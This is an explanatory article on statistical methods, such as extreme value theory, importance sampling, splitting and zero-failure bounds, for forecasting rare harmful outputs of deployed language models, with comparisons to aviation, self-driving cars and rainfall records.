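# Extreme value methods for predicting rare failures of deployed AI systems

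## What is estimated when a failure is too rare to appear in testing?

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually tests it on a fixed set of queries and counts the failures. Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size is unlikely to show them, but they may still occur in use because the public will send the system far more queries than any tester could. These are called tail failures, after the tail of a probability distribution, where improbable values lie.

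Other fields had to estimate the probability of rare events long before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, existed. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) mention the accident rate of commercial aircraft, the prevalence of rare diseases and the frequency of faults in mass production. Researchers have begun to adapt three families of methods from that work to language models. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the worst cases observed so far. Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them to correct for the change in distribution. Splitting divides the path to a rare failure into a series of less rare stages.

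Anthropic's plain-language summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries every day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Even if each user sent only one query a week, a test of 1,000 queries would equal less than a millionth of one week's traffic. The evaluation set is the m queries tested before release, and the deployment scale, n, is the number of queries the system will answer in use.

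Suppose that every query has one chance in a million of producing a failure. A test with m = 1,000 will then show no failure 99.9% of the time. A deployment with n = 1 billion will produce about 1,000 failures, since 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, work the same probability for a million queries a day and get one harmful output a day on average. (On about 37% of days there would be none, and on some days two or three.)

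Safety work itself makes failures too rare to appear in testing. Dorman and colleagues note that many newly trained models frequently give undesirable answers. Developers then use further training and guardrails to make those answers improbable, so the failures that remain are the ones a test of ordinary size is least likely to find.

### Rare queries and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few people send the query that causes it. For example, a medical assistant might misread every question that gives the dose in an obsolete unit, but perhaps only one user in a million writes that way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes the risk of highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs to the fact that training rewards good performance on average.

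A failure can also be rare because an ordinary query very rarely produces a bad answer. The same assistant might answer a common question about aspirin correctly 999,999 times and wrongly once. This is possible because language models usually generate answers partly at random. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

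A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and in the limit of T = 0 the software always picks the most likely one. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same answer to the same query every time. A test that uses greedy decoding therefore examines only one answer to each query, out of the enormous number that users might receive at a higher temperature.

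Angell and colleagues measured how much such a test can miss. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with no added attempt to get around the models' safeguards. Another trained model judged whether each answer was harmful. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Olmo-3-7B, the least affected of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request and less safe after that.

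The higher percentages depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, even if every answer were harmless.

### Four measures of risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query, p, as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single sample shows only whether the behaviour occurred in that answer, whereas p can take any value from 0 to 1. Two queries may each have drawn a safe answer in testing although one has p = 0.01 and the other p = 0.00000001, and a developer would want to know which is which.

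A deployment consists of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ. Jones and colleagues describe its risk with three numbers. Worst-query risk is the largest of the pᵢ. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose pᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts queries that produce the behaviour fairly routinely and ignores the others. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. Query i passes without a failure with probability 1 − pᵢ, and if the answers are independent the chance that all of them pass is the product of these terms, which gives

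aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If ten of the one million queries in a deployment have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 10⁻⁸, the worst-query risk is 0.01. Ten in a million queries have p above a threshold of 0.005, so the behaviour frequency at that threshold is 10⁻⁵. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure. The ten bad queries all pass with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904, and the other 999,990 all pass with probability about 0.990. The product is about 0.895, so the aggregate risk is a little over 10%.

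An evaluation that samples 1,000 of the million queries at random would almost certainly miss this. It would include one of the ten bad queries about 1% of the time, and even then a single sampled answer would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

The three numbers don't always rise and fall together. The table compares the worked example (deployment A) with two other invented deployments of the same size.

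| Deployment of one million queries | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency above 0.005 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten queries at 0.01, the rest at 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | about 10% |
| B: one query at 0.5, the rest at 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | about 50% |
| C: every query at 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | about 63% |

A developer would rank deployment B first by worst-query risk, A first by behaviour frequency, and C first by aggregate risk, although C contains no query that looks dangerous.

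The remedies differ too. In A, a filter that blocked the ten bad queries would cut the aggregate risk from about 10% to about 1%. In B, the single bad query matters more than its rarity suggests if an attacker can find it, because the attacker can resend it and has a 0.75 probability of succeeding at least once in two attempts. In C, no filter on queries would help, since each query contributes the same tiny share of the risk. The developer would have to change the model, check its answers before users see them, or accept the risk. C is an extreme case, but Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

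If deployment A grew to a billion queries with the same proportions, worst-query risk would still be 0.01 and behaviour frequency still 10⁻⁵, but the expected number of failures would be about 110 and the aggregate risk would be practically 100%. Once aggregate risk is that high, it can't distinguish a bad system from a much worse one, and the expected number of failures (the sum of the pᵢ) is more useful. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, aggregate risk remains the relevant measure, and the developer needs it to be close to zero.

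### The statistical vocabulary

All of these measures depend on how elicitation probabilities vary from query to query. Statisticians describe this distribution with the survival function, S(t), which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds t. Behaviour frequency is the survival function at the chosen threshold.

Conversely, a quantile is the level that a chosen share of queries reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use the level that the top 1/n of queries reach, written here as Q(n). Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. In deployment A, Q(100,000) is 0.01, while Q(10,000) is only 10⁻⁸.

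An order statistic is an observed value identified by its rank. If a tester measures p for 1,000 queries and sorts the results from highest to lowest, the top value is a rough estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth value is a somewhat steadier estimate of Q(100). No value in the list estimates Q(1,000,000), the level that matters for a deployment of a million queries. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries. The forecast is only approximate because the maximum varies randomly from sample to sample. In about 37% of samples of size n, no query reaches Q(n).

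The simplest way to measure each p is plain Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing k answers to the query, having the judge mark the failures, and dividing the number of failures by k. This estimate is correct on average, but for small p its typical relative error is about 1/√(kp). With p = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 answers contains about 100 failures, and the typical error is about 10%. With p = 10⁻⁸, the same precision takes ten billion answers to one query. A sample of 10,000 would give an estimate of zero 99.99% of the time, although a count of zero still sets an upper limit on p at a stated level of confidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as an example of a range that plain sampling cannot feasibly reach.

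If the unwanted behaviour is one fixed sentence, a tester who can read the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get p exactly, without sampling, however small p is. Jones and colleagues used this kind of calculation in most of their misuse experiments. But most harmful answers can be worded in too many ways for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities.

### What each family of methods needs and returns

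Extreme value theory extrapolates from the elicitation probabilities of m evaluation queries to quantiles for a much larger number of queries, n. The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues transforms the ten highest probabilities, fits a straight line to them and extends the line to deployment scale. The extended line gives estimates of worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and, when combined with the probabilities already measured, aggregate risk. The tester only needs to observe small differences in elicitation probability among queries that seem safe, not a failure in the usual sense. The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the pattern among the highest observed values continues beyond them.

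Angell and colleagues use a form of importance sampling to estimate p, the probability that the target model, the one under study, fails on a given query. The tester samples answers to the query from a proposal, an altered model that fails more often than the target model, and a judge identifies the failures. The tester then weights each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target model therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all the samples estimates p. The tester must be able to compute both probabilities for every sampled answer, and the proposal must be capable of every failure that the target model could produce. The tester can also apply the method to queries by oversampling those likely to cause failures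 and then reweighting them.

Splitting requires a score that rises as an input or a half-written answer gets closer to failure. The tester estimates the chance of reaching a first level of the score, then the chance of reaching each further level from the one before, and multiplies these chances together. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million, though the tester never has to estimate a chance smaller than one in ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related simulation that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. Like importance sampling, these staged methods estimate a probability, and when they succeed they also produce examples of the failure to study.

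*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) objects that importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce many failures during evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The danger is small for text that stays on a researcher's disk, but much greater for an agent that can move money or delete files. The tail forecast needs only a small set of new tasks and is not designed to cause failures.

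Importance sampling and extreme value theory can be used together, because the first can deal with rare answers and the second with rare queries. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate p for each query in an evaluation set, then apply extreme value theory to those estimates to predict the worst case among queries that the model has not yet seen.

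## How much does a test with no failures prove?

A developer whose test shows no failures can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Let f be the chance that a query drawn at random from the deployment, answered once, produces a failure. Then f is the average of the queries' elicitation probabilities, and n queries produce n × f failures on average.

If each of the m trials in the test draws a fresh query independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)^m. A larger f makes a clean test less likely, and the 95% upper bound is the value of f at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

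(1 − f)^m = 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

If the true rate were higher than this, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a quick approximation. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, f ≈ 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually write it as 3/n, where n is the number of trials. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 0.00299 and the rule gives 0.003. Surgeons face the same question when a new operation has harmed none of its first patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to them and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

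A developer needs about three million clean trials (2,995,731 by the exact formula) to support a failure rate below one in a million. A clean test of 1,000 queries supports only a rate below 0.3%, and at that rate a deployment of a billion queries would produce three million failures. To claim that n queries will produce less than one failure on average, a developer must show that the failure rate f is below 1/n. That takes 3n clean trials, so the test would have to be three times as large as the deployment.

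The bound also applies only to the average. In deployment B, with its single bad query, f is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a tester could correctly conclude that f is below one in a million and still miss the danger from an attacker who knows that query.

A tester also cannot reach three million trials by drawing 3,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries, because answers to the same query are not independent draws from the deployment. If all the failures come from one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of the queries that cause them.

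### When the test shows some failures

For k failures in m trials, the upper bound on the failure rate f is the value at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. An upper bound of one in a million requires 3.0 million trials if there are no failures, 4.7 million if there is one, 6.3 million if there are two, and about 17 million if there are ten.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson introduced in 1934, adds a lower limit, the value of f at which k or more failures would be equally surprising. A 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so after a clean test its upper limit is about 3.7/m rather than 3/m. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, a more than two hundredfold difference. The common textbook interval, which relies on the bell curve, is unsuitable here because it has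 zero width after a clean test, which wrongly implies that failures are impossible.

### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

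That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A test with no reported injuries would need only 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

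Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

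Butler and Finelli also looked at whether developers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the fitted line reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Language models also run quickly, so a large developer could test three million queries, but that speed also lets the deployment grow to billions of queries.

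Even at the aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They concluded that engineers had no way to demonstrate such reliability in complex software before it went into use.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), by the same two researchers, notes that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then limit the claim, such as whether the program that marks the answers (the judge, with language models) is right. The paper also denies that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

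### What prior beliefs add

To state the probability that f is below 3/m, an assessor needs a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes beliefs about f before the test. The rule of three uses no prior, so its 95% is not that probability. Using Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior at each value of f by (1 − f)^m, the chance of a clean test at that value, and rescales the result to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which describes the assessor's beliefs after the test.

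Suppose two assessors see the same 1,000 trials with no failures. The first began with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The second began with the beliefs the first assessor would hold after a million such trials, because similar models had good records.

| | Uniform prior | Confident prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next query fails, before the test | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,002 |
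| Chance that the next query fails, after the test | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 1,001,002 |
| Expected failures in a billion queries, after the test | about 1 million | about 1,000 |
| Probability that f is below one in a million, after the test | 0.1% | 63% |

The assessors saw the same evidence, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000. The test hardly changed the forecast of the second assessor, who had already given a 63% probability to a failure rate below one in a million.

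Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence in their calculations. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will survive a billion hours must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without failing. If the engineer has watched only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that the system will survive a million, the remaining confidence must come from the prior. In one of their examples, the prior needed already gave a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began.

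Choosing a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because there are several candidates. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After 1,000 clean trials, it puts the chance that the next query fails at about 1 in 2,000, half the chance the uniform prior gives. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that such priors can lead to conflicting recommendations, and that choosing one to be cautious can backfire when the result is used in a later decision. They advise assessors to candidly put everything they know into the prior.

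### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may know too little to state a full prior distribution honestly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under assessment.

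Let g be the design goal and b the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. For a clean test, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at g, the highest rate consistent with the belief, and the other 10% just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by (1 − g)/(1 − b), which is barely above one.

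Zhao and colleagues set b at the human death rate per mile and the goal g at a hundredth of it. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the assessor has only 10% confidence in the goal, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles. For a language model with b = 10⁻⁶ and g = 10⁻⁸, the same formula gives about 755,000 trials without a failure at the original starting odds and 5.2 million at 1 to 9.

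The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior belief, and an assessor who was already 95% confident that the system met the design goal would need no test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for a car such confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately. A language model's developer would need an equally good argument for being confident. No number of trials without failures can support a bound tighter than the design goal, because the stated belief gives no reason to expect anything better.

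Updates to the system weaken the case further. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles and the manufacturer then changes the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong belief in the design goal applied only to that version. AI developers, who replace their models often, would face the same difficulty.

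A more conservative prior can also require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered the claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests without failure. Under a uniform prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 requests without a failure. The requirement rose to 46,861 when they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate and used the worst prior consistent with them. The worst prior for this claim may be too optimistic for a different one, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

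### Kinds of failure not yet seen

A tester may also want to know how likely the next trial is to show a kind of failure not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for problems of this type in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials.

Suppose 2,000 trials produce 40 failures. One kind of failure occurs 28 times, another eight times, and four kinds occur once each. The estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure is 4/2,000, or 0.2%. To see why, imagine removing one trial and comparing it with the other 1,999. It would show a new kind of failure only if that kind occurred once, which is true of four of the 2,000 trials.

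A developer also needs to know how many unseen kinds of failure make up the 0.2% and how severe they are, and the estimate gives neither. It also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures, since narrower categories produce more kinds seen exactly once. It is the probability that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure, not the number of new kinds that a billion further queries will reveal. After a test with no failures, the estimate is zero because no kind has occurred once, although the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3/m.

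### Why a count of failures is not enough

All of these calculations use only whether each trial passed or failed, not the elicitation probability behind it. If 12 of 1,000 test queries had an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the rest were practically safe, the test would still have no failures 89% of the time, and the rule of three would then give the same bound as for a system with no such queries. Extreme value theory can distinguish the two systems because it uses the measured probabilities.

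The record should also show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that count errors by a car's safety monitor without separating false alarms from missed dangers. It finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

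A better sampling scheme, such as importance sampling or splitting, can also get more information out of the same number of trials.

The remaining option is to assume some structure that connects common events to rare ones. Engineers have done this by having three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible test could confirm the independence. If each program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence implies a joint failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence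 predicted.

Extreme value theory's assumption about the tail is structural too, but a tester can at least compare it with the highest scores observed so far.

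## What does extreme value theory say about cases worse than any yet seen?

Extreme value theory rests on two theorems about the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows one known family of distributions, and the values above a high threshold approximately follow another, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. An analyst can therefore fit one of these families to the highest observations and extrapolate beyond them. Hydrologists were among the first to do this, because engineers have to build dams and drains for floods larger than any on record.

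### The largest of many draws

Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Mₙ tends to rise as n grows, so statisticians subtract a number bₙ from it and divide by a positive number aₙ before asking whether its distribution settles down. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem applies if, for some choice of these numbers, the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converges to a limit that isn't concentrated on a single value. The limit must then have the form

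G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where G(z) is the probability that the rescaled maximum is at most z. This is the generalized extreme value distribution, and the formula holds wherever the square bracket is positive. The number μ sets the position of the distribution and σ its spread. The tail shape, ξ (the Greek letter xi), determines how quickly very large values become improbable. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}. Fisher and Tippett studied the problem in 1928, and Gnedenko worked out in 1943 which distributions lead to which limit. Later work extended the theorem to sequences in which nearby values are weakly dependent.

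The exponential distribution shows how a limit arises. If each draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the chance that all n independent draws stay below z + ln n is (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−z)), which is the case ξ = 0.

Tails fall into three types, depending on whether ξ is negative, zero or positive. The table shows how the typical maximum for each type changes when the number of draws grows a thousandfold.

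| Type | Tail shape | Examples | Effect of 1,000 times as many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | ξ = 0, roughly exponential | Normal, exponential | For an exponential with mean 1, the maximum rises by about 6.9 |
| Fréchet | ξ > 0, heavy | Pareto, Cauchy | If a draw exceeds x with probability 1/x, the maximum becomes 1,000 times as large |
| Reverse Weibull | ξ < 0, bounded | Uniform | For numbers between 0 and 1, the gap between the maximum and 1 shrinks to a thousandth |

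Tail shape depends on the scale of measurement. If X exceeds x with probability 1/x, its tail is heavy, with ξ = 1. The logarithm of X then exceeds y with probability e^(−y), so its tail has ξ = 0. Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, so their tail can't be heavy, but they can have a heavy tail after a transformation.

### When the limit is missing or slow

Some common distributions have no limit of this kind. Suppose that each of 1,024 people tosses a coin until it lands tails and counts the heads before that. This count is a geometric variable, and it reaches k with probability 2^(−k). There is a 37% chance that nobody reaches ten heads and a 61% chance that nobody reaches eleven. With more people the likely maximum rises, but it always falls on one of a few neighbouring whole numbers, so its distribution keeps large jumps and never settles into a smooth curve.

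Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky explain in *Discrete Extremes* (2017) that an unbounded whole-number variable can have a limit only if the chance of exceeding k + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding k, approaches 1 as k grows. The coin fails this condition because its ratio is always one half. Poisson and negative binomial counts also fail it.

The same difficulty can affect a tester who samples 20 answers to each query and counts the bad ones, because the counts are whole numbers with many ties. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) also lists the binomial distribution, which describes such a count for a single query, among those without a limit. To avoid this problem, Hitz and colleagues treat each count as a continuous value rounded down and fit the tail of the continuous value. In their tests, this worked better than the ordinary method when many observations were tied and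 about equally well otherwise.

Even where a limit exists, maxima may approach it slowly. The maximum of n normal draws has a Gumbel limit, but the gap between its true distribution and that limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n. Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of aₙ and bₙ makes it shrink faster, as Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) recount in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*. The gap is only a few percentage points at a million draws, but halving it takes a trillion draws, and small errors in a fit grow as the extrapolation gets longer.

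At any practical sample size, a distribution with a slightly negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper bound, describes the maxima of normal draws better than the Gumbel limit does. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives that parameter as about −1/(2 ln n) for n draws, or −0.07 for 1,000. Maxima of exponential draws converge to the Gumbel limit very quickly. For other members of the Weibull family, which includes the exponential, even a million draws may be too few to reach that limit, according to *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012).

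### Values above a threshold

A sample of 10,000 scores has only one maximum, so a method based on maxima discards most of the information in the upper tail. Hydrologists usually take the maximum of each year, but this still discards the second-worst storm of a bad year. A method based on the second theorem uses every value above a high threshold.

Let Y be a draw and u the threshold. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, which dates from the mid-1970s, covers the same distributions as the first theorem. As u rises towards the highest possible value, the distribution of the excess Y − u, among draws that exceed u, approaches

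P(Y − u > x, given that Y > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. Its tail shape ξ is the same as in the limit for maxima, and its scale σ depends on the threshold. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|, the fitted ceiling.

If a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ describes the values above a threshold u, then one with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u) describes the values above any higher threshold v. This justifies extrapolating from the values just above u to values larger than any in the sample. The extrapolation doesn't account for a hidden failure mode whose queries are missing from the sample.

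The theorem concerns a limit, but an analyst has to work with a finite threshold. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) fitted the distribution to ten million values from the upper tail of a normal distribution. The limiting shape is zero, but the fitted shape was −0.12 above the 90th percentile and −0.09 above the 99th. The fitted tails still closely matched the true ones down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. But a negative shape implies a maximum value, and the normal distribution has none, so extrapolating far enough from those fits would give estimates that are too low.

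### From a sample to a forecast

The analyst first chooses the threshold. If it is too low, many of the values above it are ordinary ones that the theorem doesn't cover, and if it is too high, too few values remain to estimate σ and ξ. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for making this choice. They point out that most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail, so there is no "correct threshold". They advise keeping at least 20 or so values above the threshold, and keeping a smaller share of the data as the sample grows.

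The choice of threshold can change the answer considerably. Belzile and Davison applied procedures for choosing it to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua in Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen of the procedures kept between 34 and 663 of the totals and gave estimates of 108 to 125 mm for the 100-year rainfall, the daily total with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year. Another 21, which assume a heavy tail, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. In simulations where the true distribution was known, no procedure was best for every distribution, and the best threshold for estimating the 99.9th percentile usually left 10% to 13% of the data above it.

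Next comes the fit. Analysts commonly use maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable.

Two plots help to check the result. A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which the values above v exceed it. Under a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, this average is [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ), so the points should lie near a straight line. The line rises for a heavy tail, stays level for an exponential one and falls for a bounded one. A quantile plot compares the ordered observations with the values that the fitted distribution predicts for those ranks. If the fit is good, the points lie near the diagonal. Both plots are least reliable at the far right, where there are few observations. For the Padua rainfall, one of the fits looked good on a quantile plot, but the uncertainty about its highest values was very wide.

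If the fit is acceptable, the analyst can compute a return level, the value that one draw in N exceeds on average. Let ζ (zeta) be the share of draws above the threshold. A draw then exceeds x with probability ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the return level:

x_N = u + (σ/ξ)[(Nζ)^ξ − 1].

At ξ = 0 the formula becomes u + σ ln(Nζ). For a deployment of N queries, x_N is the quantile Q(N), the forecast of worst-query risk.

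### An example with a million queries

Suppose a tester gives each of 10,000 queries a severity score, and 100 score above 10. Then u = 10 and ζ = 0.01. Let the fitted scale be σ = 2. The table shows the forecasts for three possible tail shapes.

| Tail shape | One query in 1,000 exceeds | One in 10,000 exceeds | One in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| ξ = 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 28.4 |
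| ξ = 0.2 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 63.1 |

The three tails give nearly the same levels in the first column, and the tester has about ten scores beyond those levels. At one in a million, where the tester has no scores, the levels differ by a factor of more than three. With ξ = −0.2, no query can score above 20.

A sample of this size is barely enough to distinguish the three shapes. With k values above the threshold, the variance of the fitted shape is roughly (1 + ξ)²/k. If ξ = 0 and k = 100, the standard error is 0.1, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 and covers every row of the table. Narrowing the interval to between −0.05 and 0.05 would require about 1,500 values above the threshold, or 150,000 queries. Even then, forecasts of the value exceeded once in a million queries would range from about 25 to 33 with σ held at 2.

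The forecast also needs an interval. The simplest is symmetric, extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If a fit to 100 values gives ξ = 0 and σ = 2, this interval runs from about 15 to 42. The lower end is implausible, because the worst of the 10,000 test queries would typically have scored around 19 already.

A profile-likelihood interval avoids this problem. For each candidate return level, the analyst finds the best fit consistent with it, and keeps the level if that fit isn't much worse than the best fit overall. In this example the interval runs from roughly 21 to 70, extending much further above the estimate than below it. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reported that, in simulations with 60 values above the threshold, symmetric 95% intervals for a high quantile were only about half as wide as profile-likelihood ones.

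Assuming that ξ is exactly zero gives a much narrower interval, about 25 to 32, because only σ remains uncertain. This extra precision is only as trustworthy as the assumption. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption, on a transformed scale, when they fit a straight line to language-model results.

The worst of N cases can exceed the return level x_N, even if x_N is known exactly. Each of N independent draws exceeds x_N with probability 1/N, so the chance that none does is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. At least one draw therefore exceeds x_N about 63% of the time, and at least two do about 26% of the time.

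To find a level that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded in a million queries, a developer must compute the return level for about 19.5 million queries. This is only slightly higher than the return level for one million queries if the tail is bounded (19.1 instead of 18.4), but the increase is larger if ξ = 0 (from 28.4 to 34.4) or ξ = 0.2 (from 63.1 to 114).

### Rainfall forecasts and later disasters

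In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela. This was almost three times the previous record, and the disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people (Coles and Pericchi, 2003, *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*). Earlier extreme value analyses had given no particular cause for concern.

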